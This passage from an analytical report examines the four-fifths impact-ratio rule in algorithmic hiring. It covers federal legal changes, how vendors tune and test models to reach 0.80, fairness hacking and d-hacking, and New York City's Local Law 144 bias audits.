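The courts may still move towards the office's position. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases that support a strong inference of intentional discrimination, even though Congress had amended that part to cover discriminatory results. The office borrows this approach for Title VII. In 2015, however, the Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. It required safeguards because it said liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious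 constitutional questions. Employers can't be sure which decision the Court would follow in a Title VII case.

### Changing a model before anyone applies

New Haven discarded the results of an exam that particular firefighters had studied for and passed, whereas a developer who changes a model before it scores any applicants takes nothing that anyone has earned. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in Ricci, saying that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The Office of Legal Counsel does not discuss that passage.

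Legal scholars have emphasized this difference. The office cites Richard Primus, a constitutional scholar, on the tension between disparate impact and equal protection. But his 2010 article, *The Future of Disparate Impact*, set out three ways to read Ricci, and only one makes disparate-impact law generally incompatible with equal treatment. On another reading, the problem in New Haven was that the city's remedy harmed identifiable, innocent people. A change to a model's design would usually be acceptable under that reading, because nobody can say who would have been selected otherwise.

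Pauline Kim, who wrote the article on the four-fifths rule with Raghavan, argued in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that developers make many choices when building a model and can take race into account in some of them without discriminating against anyone. For example, checking whether a model predicts equally well for Black and white workers requires data on race but gives neither group an advantage.

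Timing does not settle every case. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model on last year's applicants and picks the one with the highest impact ratio. No new applicant has received a score yet, so this looks like design. But if the developer rejected a more accurate version purely to reach 0.80, a court that followed the Office of Legal Counsel could treat the choice as a racial one. The developer would be much safer if the versions were equally accurate, since the rejected ones would then have had no business advantage. Software also makes it harder to separate design from later adjustment, because a firm may revise its model every few months, after scoring one group of applicants and before scoring the next.

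### What employers lose

Employers may be worse off in one respect without the guidelines. The National Law Review points out that rescission would remove the safe harbour for employers that validate their tests but leave the underlying liability in place. An employer that followed the 1978 guidelines could point to an officially approved method. Once the EEOC withdraws them, the employer must defend its method in court without that backing, though judges may still find the old validation principles persuasive.

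The agencies' promise not to pursue most employers with a good "bottom line" would lose most of its value too. The EEOC now intends to bring as few disparate-impact cases as it can, so it will probably leave nearly every employer alone, whatever its ratio. The remaining risk comes from private plaintiffs and state officials, whom the promise never bound.

State rules will mostly outlast the federal text. California adopted the Uniform Guidelines in its employment regulations, and courts often presume that a state that adopts a specific federal text keeps the version it adopted, unless it has chosen to follow later changes. California employers could therefore be consulting a federal document that the EEOC no longer endorses. The outcome in New Jersey is less clear, because its civil rights division promised to apply the guidelines only as far as federal agencies do, and the EEOC may soon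 stop applying them. The state's own ban on practices with a disproportionately negative effect would still stand, because it never depended on a federal number.

Trump's order also told the Attorney General to examine whether federal authority overrides certain state laws, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. Title VII leaves state discrimination laws in force unless those laws require or permit something Title VII forbids. If the Supreme Court decided that adjusting a model to meet a ratio was discrimination, a state would struggle to defend a law that required a ratio of 0.80. California and New Jersey require no particular ratio, so their rules are easier to defend.

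### The form behind New York City's categories

An impact ratio also depends on which groups are compared, and employers have taken their list of groups largely from a federal form, the EEO-1. Since 1966 the form has required large private employers to report their workers' race and sex by type of job. The EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing it in July. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the commission voted 2–1 to do so on 8 December.

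The EEOC based its July proposal partly on the June opinion. It argued that making employers sort workers by race is itself a racial classification, and that employers might discriminate to improve their figures. It also observed that an employer with no statistical imbalance might wrongly conclude that it had broken no law, the same mistake software vendors make with a ratio of 0.80. Another reason was the cost of the form, which the agency had estimated at 5.2 million hours and $273 million a year for about 110,000 employers, or roughly 47 hours and $2,500 each.

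Kalpana Kotagal, the commissioner who voted against the change, said at the meeting that discrimination would become harder to prove. Lucas has replied that the agency can still subpoena figures during an investigation. But NPR reports that investigators often looked at EEO-1 data when they began an inquiry, and a subpoena does little to help them decide which of 110,000 employers to investigate.

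New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of some hiring tools but does not list the groups to test. It requires auditors to test the categories that employers must report on the EEO-1, citing section 1602.7 of the federal employment regulations, a section the EEOC proposed to delete. If employers no longer had to report any categories, a vendor could argue that audits don't have to test any. A court would probably reject this argument because it would leave the law with almost no content, but the city could remove the doubt by listing the categories itself.

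Someone would still have to choose the categories. The EEOC has changed its own many times. Morgan Lewis' *EEOC Proposes Rescinding Employer Data Reporting Requirements* (2026) notes that the agency added a "Middle Eastern or North African" option in 2024 and withdrew the option of reporting non-binary employees in 2025. Older changes were larger. According to the EEOC, its 1973 form for state and local governments counted people of Southeast Asian origin as white, while its 1978 form for private employers counted them as Asian or Pacific Islander.

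Such a change can reverse the result of a four-fifths test. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 white applicants, 30 of 100 Southeast Asian applicants and 60 of 100 other Asian applicants. Under the 1973 categories, the white group's rate is 40 per cent and the Asian group's is 60 per cent, so the impact ratio is 0.67 and the employer fails. Under the 1978 categories, the rates are 50 and 45 per cent, so the ratio is 0.90 and the employer passes. Neither grouping shows that the employer selected Southeast Asian applicants at half the rate of other Asian applicants.

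Some of these categories will survive in state law. Jackson Lewis, a law firm, reports that California's pay-data rules and a new Massachusetts law on workforce reporting largely build on the EEO-1 system. But the data collected under those laws mostly cover employees, and an impact ratio requires figures on applicants. The EEOC's plan to end record-keeping under the Uniform Guidelines could therefore affect the ratio more than the loss of the EEO-1. An employer that never asks applicants their race or sex can't calculate its ratio, and a rejected applicant would find it much harder to calculate.

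### Contracts and code

If a vendor's contract promises a client that its tool will keep an impact ratio of at least 0.80, that promise remains enforceable after the EEOC withdraws the guidelines. A promise to comply with "applicable law" would change with the law. Promising a fixed ratio may now be risky, because the vendor could have to choose between breaking its contract and adjusting a model for a reason the Justice Department considers unlawful.

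Software is even slower to change. If a developer copied a 0.80 threshold from a tutorial in 2020, it will still be in the code after the EEOC rescinds the guidelines, unless somebody edits it. Developers may copy the threshold from older programs into newer ones, and a programmer who looks up its legal source may find only a rescinded federal rule. The 10²⁶-operation threshold for AI training also outlived the executive order that introduced it.

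DLA Piper's *US federal* advises employers to keep monitoring adverse impact, which the ratio measures, despite the June opinion. The National Law Review gives the same advice and recommends working through lawyers, so that legal privilege can keep the analysis confidential. That protects an employer from having its own figures used against it in court, but it may also prevent applicants and regulators from ever learning what the employer found or what it changed as a result.

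## How firms build and test models to clear the line

A court or agency usually calculates an impact ratio after an employer has made its decisions, to help show whether the result needs an explanation. A developer who writes 0.80 into training software does so before anyone has applied, and can keep changing the model until the ratio is high enough. Raghavan and Kim call the first use retrospective and the second prospective. They accept that comparing selection rates is a reasonable starting point for judging past decisions, but argue that it creates poor incentives as a target.

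Industrial psychologists have long checked their tests for adverse impact before an employer uses them. They consider the adverse impact ratio alongside evidence of validity, then decide whether to adjust, replace or accept the test. Software can now enforce the ratio automatically, which makes it easier to find a model that passes but leaves the developer with little idea of the alternatives. A developer who would rather the model not rely heavily on where candidates went to university has to specify that in advance, or the software will not account for it.

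### Why the search stops at 0.80

An ordinary training procedure looks for the model whose predictions best match the data. Adding the four-fifths rule turns this into a constrained problem:

maximise accuracy(m), subject to r(m) ≥ 0.80

Suppose the most accurate model is right 85 per cent of the time and has an impact ratio of 0.70 on the developer's data, and each 0.05 increase in the ratio lowers accuracy by one percentage point. The best model with a ratio of 0.80 is then right 83 per cent of the time, and the best with a ratio of 0.90 is right 81 per cent of the time. The software discards every model below 0.80 and picks the most accurate of the rest. That is the model at 0.80, since a higher ratio would lower accuracy and earn no credit.

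This happens only when raising the ratio lowers accuracy. If the most accurate model already has a ratio of 0.90, the constraint changes nothing. A cautious developer might also require 0.85, to allow for differences between the test data and the real applicants, and the search would then tend to stop there. Either way, a developer acting in good faith would often get a ratio just above the required figure, so such a ratio is weak evidence of gaming.

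The constraint also does not specify how to raise the ratio. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and a model passes 60 per cent of the men and 42 per cent of the women, a ratio of 0.70. The next table shows three ways to raise it to 0.80.

| Change | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 420 | 0.70 |
| Pass more women | 600 | 480 | 0.80 |
| Pass fewer men | 525 | 420 | 0.80 |
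| Keep the total at 1,020 | 566 | 454 | 0.80 |

Raising the women's rate to 48 per cent gives 60 more women an interview. Cutting the men's rate to 52.5 per cent takes interviews away from 75 men without giving one to any woman, though the 420 women who pass will face fewer rivals. An employer with exactly 1,020 interview slots would have to replace 34 men with 34 women. All three changes satisfy the four-fifths rule equally, and the software will select whichever reduces accuracy the least.

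### The method Congress banned

In theory, the most accurate way to equalise selection rates is to rank each group separately and take the same share from the top of each. The US Employment Service once made this possible by reporting each person's score on its General Aptitude Test Battery as a percentile among Black, Hispanic or other test-takers. The Justice Department challenged the practice in 1986, a National Academy of Sciences study recommended keeping it, and Congress prohibited it in 1991, according to *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan et al., 2019).

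Vendors therefore tend to use data on race and sex while building a model but leave both out of the finished model's inputs. Some also remove inputs closely correlated with either, which can throw away useful information. Suppose experience with a certain machine predicts performance for everyone, but more men than women have that experience. Removing that input may raise the women's selection rate, but it also makes the model worse at telling strong female candidates from weak ones. Some of the strongest women may then lose their places to weaker ones, a loss the impact ratio does not measure.

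### Random models and perfect ones

The ratio depends on who passes, regardless of whether they can do the job. Raghavan and Kim point out that a model that scores people at random will satisfy any test that compares selection rates. This is true on average, though with few applicants a random model can fail by chance. But a perfect model can fail too. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women can do the job, and the model picks exactly those 100 people, the ratio is 0.67.

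A model can also be accurate for one group and useless for another. Suppose half of the 100 men and half of the 100 women are qualified. The model picks the 50 qualified men, then picks 50 women at random, of whom about 25 are qualified. The ratio of selection rates is 1.0, but about 25 qualified women are rejected. The employer may also conclude from the new recruits' performance that women are worse at the job.

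*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of AI résumé screening, uses the phrase "Illusion of Neutrality" for tools that look unbiased because they are bad at the task. Such a tool would probably do well on a test that measured only selection rates.

The impact ratio ignores who is qualified, which is an advantage when the employer's records are wrong. If managers have undervalued women in performance reviews, a model trained on those reviews can repeat the bias, and a measure that treats the reviews as correct will not detect it. The impact ratio doesn't use the reviews, so it can still reveal the gap. *Fairness Is Not Enough* describes a related result from Sariola and colleagues, who analysed data from a large study of age discrimination in hiring. Some of their models appeared unbiased by conventional measures, but when the researchers corrected biased labels in the test data, they found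 a ten-point gap between groups. The ratio is therefore useful for checking an employer's definition of success, though it can't show whether a model works.

### What vendors said they did

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* reviewed the websites of 18 companies that sold algorithmic hiring assessments. Of these, 15 at least mentioned bias, 7 discussed compliance or adverse impact, and 3 (HireVue, PredictiveHire and pymetrics) named the four-fifths rule. HireVue and pymetrics described testing a model, removing or down-weighting the inputs that contributed to any gap between groups, and testing again. Both companies reported that this could greatly reduce adverse impact with little loss of accuracy. PredictiveHire told customers that "AI bias is testable, hence fixable."

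These were marketing claims, and three companies out of 18 are too few to show that the whole industry built its models around the four-fifths rule. But every vendor that made concrete claims about removing bias referred to equal outcomes and the rule, and had good legal reasons to do so. An acceptable ratio reduced a client's legal risk and meant the client did not have to validate the assessment, so validation became a business decision. Few of the vendors' websites explained how, or whether, they validated their models.

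The third step of a disparate-impact case gave vendors another reason to shrink gaps between groups. If a vendor could easily do so without harming accuracy, a plaintiff could argue that the adjusted model was a less discriminatory alternative that the employer should have used. A vendor might therefore adjust a model even if it could have justified the original in court.

### Inside one vendor's process

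The pymetrics routine is unusually well documented because the company let outsiders read its code. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, explain how it worked in the summer of 2020:

1. Between 50 and 100 of a client's best employees in a role played twelve short games based on psychological experiments.
2. The company trained a model to tell these employees apart from a comparison group of other players.
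3. It tested the model on a separate group, typically more than 10,000 people who had disclosed their race and sex. It built this group to contain equal shares of each category.
4. It calculated the impact ratio at two cut-offs, one that passed the top half of players and one that passed the top 30 per cent.
5. It searched for a combination of inputs that predicted well and had a ratio of at least 0.80 at both cut-offs. If it found none, it could work with the client to change which employees counted as high performers, or abandon the model.

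Changing the list of high performers could improve the model or only its ratio. If managers had left good saleswomen off the list, adding them would correct a cause of the gap. But if the client dropped its best salesmen because the model would not pass with them included, the change would improve only the ratio.

Wilson and colleagues confirmed that the code calculated the ratio correctly and did not use race or sex as inputs. They fed the code manipulated employee data but could not get a biased model past its checks. Nothing in the software stopped staff from uploading an untested model, but pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors concluded that the company had passed.

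Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to Northeastern University, which received the money before the auditors delivered their findings. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, though the paper states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results. The agreed scope matters more than the payment, because the auditors had promised not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule, and they did not examine whether the games predicted job performance. They established that pymetrics, as it claimed, produced models that reached 0.80 on its own test group.

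The auditors also agreed not to test combinations of race and sex, although pymetrics was interested in them. According to Wilson and colleagues, a company can choose a less accurate model to meet a regulator's standard of fairness, but doing so to meet one that regulators have not set could create grounds for a legal dispute. A firm that takes this view has legal reasons to meet the official threshold without going much beyond it.

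Vendors' current practice is harder to determine. *Auditing Algorithmic Bias in Hiring*, an HR guide from 4Spot Consulting, recommends much the same routine for employers who use a scoring rubric. Under the guide's advice, employers revise the rubric, put it into use if the projected ratio "clears 0.80", and check the next 60 days of decisions. If the ratio is still too low, they change the offending item again or remove it. At least one consultancy therefore still recommends the 0.80 target, but the guide doesn't show how many employers work this way.

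### How the test data affect the ratio

A model's impact ratio depends on the people it is tested on. Raghavan and Kim note that a model may pass in New York City and fail in Atlanta or Phoenix, or fail in New York a few years later.

The women in the test data must resemble the women who apply, as well as being there in the right number. Suppose a model passes 60 per cent of graduates and 30 per cent of non-graduates, whatever their sex. Two-thirds of the men who apply are graduates, so half of the men pass. If a fifth of the women who apply are graduates, 36 per cent of them pass, and the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.72. But if half of the women in the vendor's test data are graduates, their pass rate there is 45 per cent and the ratio is 0.90. The reported figure would be the same whether the vendor chose those women to raise the ratio or guessed wrong about who would apply.

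Test data with equal shares of each group, like the data pymetrics used, gives more precise estimates for small groups, but the people within each group may still differ from a client's applicants. Wilson and colleagues could not fully check whether they did. The company said it retested models on real applicants after deployment and replaced any that failed, a sensible safeguard that the audit did not cover.

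For some tools, the firm can even choose whom to count as candidates. Raghavan and Kim give the example of software that searches a platform and recommends ten people to a recruiter, none of whom has applied. Suppose six are men and four are women. If the pool is everyone on the platform, with 5,000 men and 5,000 women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.67. If it is only the people who work in the right industry, say 600 men and 400 women, the ratio is 1.0. Restricting the pool to qualified people is often reasonable, but a firm that can choose after seeing both figures has an incentive to pick the pool with the higher ratio.

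Raghavan and Kim considered having a regulator collect one set of test data for everybody but concluded that this would rarely work in hiring, because a model that scores video interviews needs videos and a model that scores a questionnaire needs answers to that questionnaire.

### Choosing the measure

A firm can also change whether a model passes a fairness test by changing the measure. In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) use that term for testing several groups or measures and reporting only the convenient results. They trained a model on US survey data to predict how much medical care people would use, then compared Black and white people on twelve measures of fairness. With the same model and data, eight measures indicated a bias against Black people and four indicated a bias against white people.

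Some of the fairness measures compare how often each group gets a favourable prediction, while others compare how often the model is wrong for each group. The result does not make fairness a matter of taste, and having eight measures on one side and four on the other does not settle which to use. An employer deciding whom to interview should care about different errors from a hospital planning its budget, so somebody has to choose the measure and explain why.

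People can also disagree about the measure in good faith. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, was biased against Black people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe, which developed the tool, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Both could be right, because the overall reoffending rate was higher for Black defendants, and when rates differ, an imperfect tool generally can't meet both standards. Meding and Hagendorff cite the dispute as an example but do not accuse either side of fairness hacking.

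In Meding and Hagendorff's medical data, one measure showed a statistically significant gap of 12.1 percentage points between racial groups, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8 points. The gap was no longer significant after they corrected for the 134 characteristics they could have tested. They recommend such corrections, which protect against false alarms. But a firm that wants to avoid finding bias could test many irrelevant characteristics, apply the correction, and dismiss a 12-point racial gap as chance. They also recommend deciding in advance which groups matter, which would prevent this.

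### Ten splits of the same data

Developers usually hold back a random part of their data to test a model. In *D-Hacking* (2024), Black, Gillis and Hall examined how much the result depends on this random choice. They trained four standard kinds of model on each of two lending datasets, 2,754 Boston mortgage records and 1,000 German credit records, using software that tries to equalise men's and women's selection rates. They did this ten times, each time training on a different random 80 per cent of the records and testing on the rest.

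The next table shows the gap between men's and women's selection rates, in percentage points. "Best split" is the one of the ten splits on which logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs, had its smallest gap.

| Model | Mortgages: average gap | Mortgages: best split | Credit: average gap | Credit: best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
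| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 5.0 |

Logistic regression had by far the widest average gap in the mortgage data, but on its best split it had the narrowest gap of the four models. A lender who reported only that split could present the least fair model as the fairest. More complex models could be misreported in the same way. One neural network had an average gap of 10.8 points on the mortgage data but only 0.7 on one split.

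The credit results don't show that any model was less fair than the others. Each test used only 200 people. If half were women and the model approved about 70 per cent of everyone, the gap between men's and women's approval rates would typically vary by about 6.5 points through chance alone, and the four averages range only from 8.1 to 9.2. The mortgage results are more convincing because the tests were larger and the average for logistic regression was about twice that of the other models.

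These gaps are also differences, not ratios, so they do not show which models would pass the four-fifths rule. The same trick works with ratios, however. With true selection rates of 12 and 8 per cent, a single test of 100 men and 100 women passes about a third of the time, so a firm that ran ten such tests on separate samples would have about a 98 per cent chance of at least one pass. (Ten splits of the same data overlap, so they would offer somewhat less choice.)

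In a second experiment, Black and colleagues trained models on people from one place and tested them on people from another. On census income data, a support vector machine had the smallest gap in California, at 3.3 points, but its gap in Tennessee was 11.5. On the mortgage data, the gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 points in the county that includes Boston to 30.6 in a more rural area nearby. A developer who tests a model only where data are easiest to get could unintentionally miss a larger gap elsewhere.

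Black and colleagues call selecting models for their flattering results "d-hacking", whether or not it is deliberate. Their experiments show that it is possible, but they do not report that any particular firm has done it. The evidence that vendors retrain models until they pass is better, because vendors have described doing so and the auditors of pymetrics read the code. The suspicion that firms also pick favourable data or small samples is based on their incentives and the difficulty of catching them.

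### Making the result harder to choose

Black and colleagues propose four safeguards:

- Developers should test fairness on many splits of the data and report the uncertainty, as they already do for accuracy.
- Vendors should give customers a simple tool for testing a model on their own data.
- Firms should record every analysis they run and register their testing plan in advance.
- Regulators should test models on hypothetical applicants whom the developer has not seen, much as they test banks against imaginary crises.

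Testing on many splits takes little effort and would have immediately exposed the problem with logistic regression, but not the one in Tennessee, because every split of the Californian data contains only Californians. Testing on a customer's own data would help with that, if the customer has enough of it.

A testing plan would make it harder for a firm to hide failed attempts, but only if somebody checks the plan against the firm's records. Hidden test data are more promising for lenders, whose models often use similar financial information, than for employers whose tools require videos or games. Developers can fit a model to a hidden test if they run the test often enough, so Black and colleagues suggest that regulators replace the data regularly.

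A good legal argument also supports these safeguards. Courts have long required plaintiffs to show that a disparity is not the result of chance or of the comparison they chose. A firm that claims its model is fair should have to meet a similar standard.

### Lessons from published research

Scientists were gaming a threshold long before hiring firms had software. Journals tend to prefer statistically significant results, so a researcher with a z-score of 1.9 has a reason to try another analysis that might get past the 1.96 cutoff. Statisticians call this p-hacking. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (2019) notes that earlier studies found spikes in published z-scores just above 1.96 in economics, business and the life sciences.

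Some of the clustering comes from rounding rather than manipulation. *Detecting p-hacking* (2019) re-examined economics articles from 2005 to 2011 and found 427 test statistics of exactly 2. An estimate reported as 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 gives a test statistic of 2, whatever the unrounded figures were. When the study used a random subsample with the rounding removed, only one of its tests still detected p-hacking.

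Rounding is not the whole explanation. In *Methods Matter* (2020), Brodeur, Cook and Heyes analysed more than 21,000 tests from 25 leading economics journals and found that p-hacking and selective publication varied greatly with the research method. Articles that used instrumental variables, a technique for inferring causes without an experiment, showed more p-hacking than randomised trials did, plausibly because a randomised trial leaves the researcher fewer choices after the data come in. They saw no improvement over time. In a 2022 reply to critics who had adjusted the data for rounding, Brodeur and colleagues reported that their results held up.

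Clinical trials suggest that disclosure may help. The 2019 study found no spike just above 1.96 among results on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov, which is reassuring because drug companies have a lot of money at stake. It did find an unusually high number of significant results in the companies' late-stage trials, but that is not necessarily manipulation, since companies choose which drugs to take that far.

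Researchers testing a drug usually want a z-score above 1.96, but a firm testing its own model usually wants one below it, as Meding and Hagendorff observe, because a non-significant gap looks like an absence of discrimination. The firm's goal is easier to achieve, since luck will seldom make a useless drug look effective, while a firm with a real gap can often get a non-significant result simply by testing few people. If firms were gaming the two tests, their z-scores might cluster just below 1.96 and their impact ratios just above 0.80. Checking this would require a large collection of published results, and New York City's audits are the closest thing to one.

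### What the pressure may have achieved

Despite their criticism, Raghavan and Kim think pressure to pass can do some good. Developers can often find several models that are about equally accurate but have very different gaps between groups. A developer who looks only at accuracy might unknowingly pick the one with the widest gap, but having to report an impact ratio gives developers a reason to look for a model with a smaller one. Black and colleagues agree that developers should use this flexibility to reduce disparities, although it also makes d-hacking possible.

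There is some evidence that this has happened. HireVue and pymetrics both reported large reductions in adverse impact with little loss of accuracy, and pymetrics refused to deploy models that it could not bring up to 0.80. 4Spot Consulting describes a client whose ratio fell to 0.67 over eight months before anyone noticed. A monthly check would have caught the decline much sooner. These are the companies' own accounts, and they cover who passed a screen, not who got a job. Still, some of the changes very likely helped people.

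Once a model reaches the threshold, the constraint no longer pushes its ratio higher. If two models are equally accurate but have ratios of 0.80 and 0.95, software that only has to satisfy the constraint may return either. A developer could fix this by having the software maximize the ratio while losing no more than, say, half a percentage point of accuracy. It would then choose the 0.95 model over the 0.80 one.

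## What New York City's published hiring audits show

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since 5 July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. Employers must publish a set of impact ratios, but none of the ratios has to reach 0.80 or any other figure. News reports at the time nevertheless said companies would have to prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist", as *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recounts.

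### What employers have to publish

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. If a tool selects applicants, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. The auditor does this for men and women, the seven racial and ethnic groups on the federal EEO-1 form, and the fourteen combinations of race and sex. A full audit contains 23 ratios. The combinations can reveal gaps that employers could ignore under the 1979 federal questions and answers.

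The employer posts the ratios on its website, along with the number of applicants in each group, the source of the data, and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The employer is responsible for all this even if it bought the tool from a vendor, though the vendor may arrange the audit. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but doesn't need the city's approval.

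The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that Local Law 144 "does not require any specific actions" in response to an audit's results. In a worked example from the department's rule, an imaginary employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and 75 per cent of Hispanic men but only 25 per cent of Asian women score above average, a ratio of 0.33. The law would let the employer post that result and keep using the tool. An Asian woman who lost out could still sue under ordinary discrimination laws, and the published table would help her case.

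The city relied on publicity instead of a threshold. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other specialists, explains the theory. Job seekers would avoid employers with poor results, employers would worry about their reputations, and vendors would compete to sell fairer tools. This could work only if employers published their results and job seekers could find them.

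### What came from the Uniform Guidelines

The department says its calculations are consistent with section 4 of the Uniform Guidelines, which contains the four-fifths rule. It adopted the ratio but not the 0.80 threshold, so readers tend to apply that threshold themselves. It also left out most of the exceptions the federal agencies attached to the ratio, such as the one for unusual recruiting drives.

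The city's rule lets an auditor omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The department did not say where it got this figure, but the guidelines are the likely source. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), employers are to check for adverse impact at least once a year for each group that makes up at least 2 per cent, so the city's yearly schedule has a precedent there too. But DCI Consulting, a firm that conducts these audits, describes the federal figure as a share of the labour or applicant pool, whereas the city's is a share of whatever data the auditor uses.

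A minimum number of people would have been a better way than a percentage to identify groups that are too small to analyse. The culture-fit example has 168 applicants, so a group of four exceeds 2 per cent and the auditor must calculate a ratio for it. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, even though a gap of three percentage points could be statistically significant in a group that size.

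In the department's other worked example, about a tool that screens résumés, only one of the 23 ratios is below 0.80. The tool selected 7 of the 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Because these 17 women are less than 1 per cent of the 2,571 applicants, the auditor could omit their ratio and publish a table with no result below 0.80. The auditor would still have to explain the omission and publish the group's size and selection rate, so a determined reader could calculate the ratio.

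The audits mostly omit the same groups. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose company sells software for complying with the law, compared the 2 per cent limit with census figures in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. Native Americans and Pacific Islanders are far below the limit in New York City. People of two or more races make up about 3.4 per cent of the population, but the men and the women among them each fall below 2 per cent, so an audit could include them in its table of races and omit them from its table combining race and sex. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish the limit. Abolishing it would produce many ratios like the one for the 17 women, which are nearly meaningless for a single year but could be informative if auditors combined several years of data.

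### When real data are too few

An audit should normally use data from real applicants the tool has assessed. If there is too little for a "statistically significant bias audit", the employer may use test data, which means any other data. The term "statistically significant" is odd here, because a fair tool should usually show no significant difference however many people it has assessed. The city presumably meant that the sample should be large enough to detect a serious gap. But the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has set no requirements for statistical significance or test data, and it lets the auditor decide when the real data are insufficient.

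Employers can also pool their data with those of other firms that use the same tool. The federal guidelines let agencies consider results from elsewhere when an employer's numbers were small. But according to the U.S. Department of Labor's copy, the other employer must have used the procedure "in the same manner in similar circumstances". The city doesn't even require the firms to be hiring for the same kind of job. A bank that interviews the top 5 per cent of scorers can post an audit based largely on results from a shop that interviews nearly everyone, as long as the bank contributes its own data or has never used the tool before.

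The option to use test data gives employers a reason not to ask applicants about race and sex. The department lets employers that don't collect this information use test data, but forbids them to estimate the missing details with software. By not asking, an employer can publish a ratio based on people who did not apply and avoid the risk of publishing an embarrassing one from its own records.

About 16 per cent of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used test data, and some of those data were worthless. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the resulting ratios did not measure the tool's effects. In another report's test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

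### The above-median rule

Many tools score applicants and leave the employer to decide how to use the scores, so the city needed a substitute for the selection rate for these tools. Its first draft compared groups' average scores. The final rule calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for everyone in the sample, then divides each share by the highest one.

The published ratio measures what would happen if the employer accepted the top half of applicants, which few employers do. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and all 20 are men, the ratio for interviews is zero.

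Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) analysed this flaw in *Local Law 144* before enforcement began. In one of their theoretical examples, two groups have the same average and median, and the above-median ratio is 1.0 however much the spread of their scores differs. But if both groups average 50, with standard deviations of 6 and 14 points, a cut-off of 60 lets through about 5 per cent of the first group and 24 per cent of the second.

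An ordinary difference in averages also causes trouble in a predictable direction. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, their scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and the men's average is a quarter of a standard deviation higher.

| Share of all applicants interviewed | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.0% | 45.0% | 0.82 |
| 20% | 23.5% | 16.5% | 0.70 |
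| 10% | 12.2% | 7.8% | 0.64 |
| 5% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 0.60 |

The employer would publish 0.82 in every case, because the audit uses only the top row. The more selective the employer, the more the published ratio overstates the tool's fairness.

Filippi and colleagues also checked real data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company. The company had trained ten scoring models and passed candidates who scored at least 50 out of 100. They compared the ratios at that cut-off with the ratios at the median, by sex and by ethnicity, which made 20 comparisons. In 16 of them the two methods agreed about which groups were below four-fifths. These are the groups on which they disagreed in the other four:

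| Model | Group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the real cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| 2 | Asian | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| 3 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| 5 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.879 | 0.775 |

Using the median missed a low ratio three times and gave a false alarm once, and two of those four cases depend on a difference of a thousandth or less at the median. That is fairly weak evidence against the rule, but the company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, where the median should work best. A firm that interviews only the top few per cent would probably see larger differences. All the authors worked at Holistic AI, which sells these audits, but they were criticising a calculation that its clients have to publish.

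### What 116 audits reported

Gerchick and colleagues searched for audits for about 18 months from the start of enforcement. There was no central collection, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching employers' careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so anyone who had not saved a copy lost the earlier results. The researchers found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and, where the report named it, one type of job. The reports came from 31 organisations, which included only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500.

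In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. Gerchick and colleagues also counted each set of comparisons separately, treating a tool's results by sex and by race as two sets, and found a ratio below 0.80 in 23 per cent of the sets. In 41 per cent of the sets with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern, as one would expect if many of the low ratios came from small groups.

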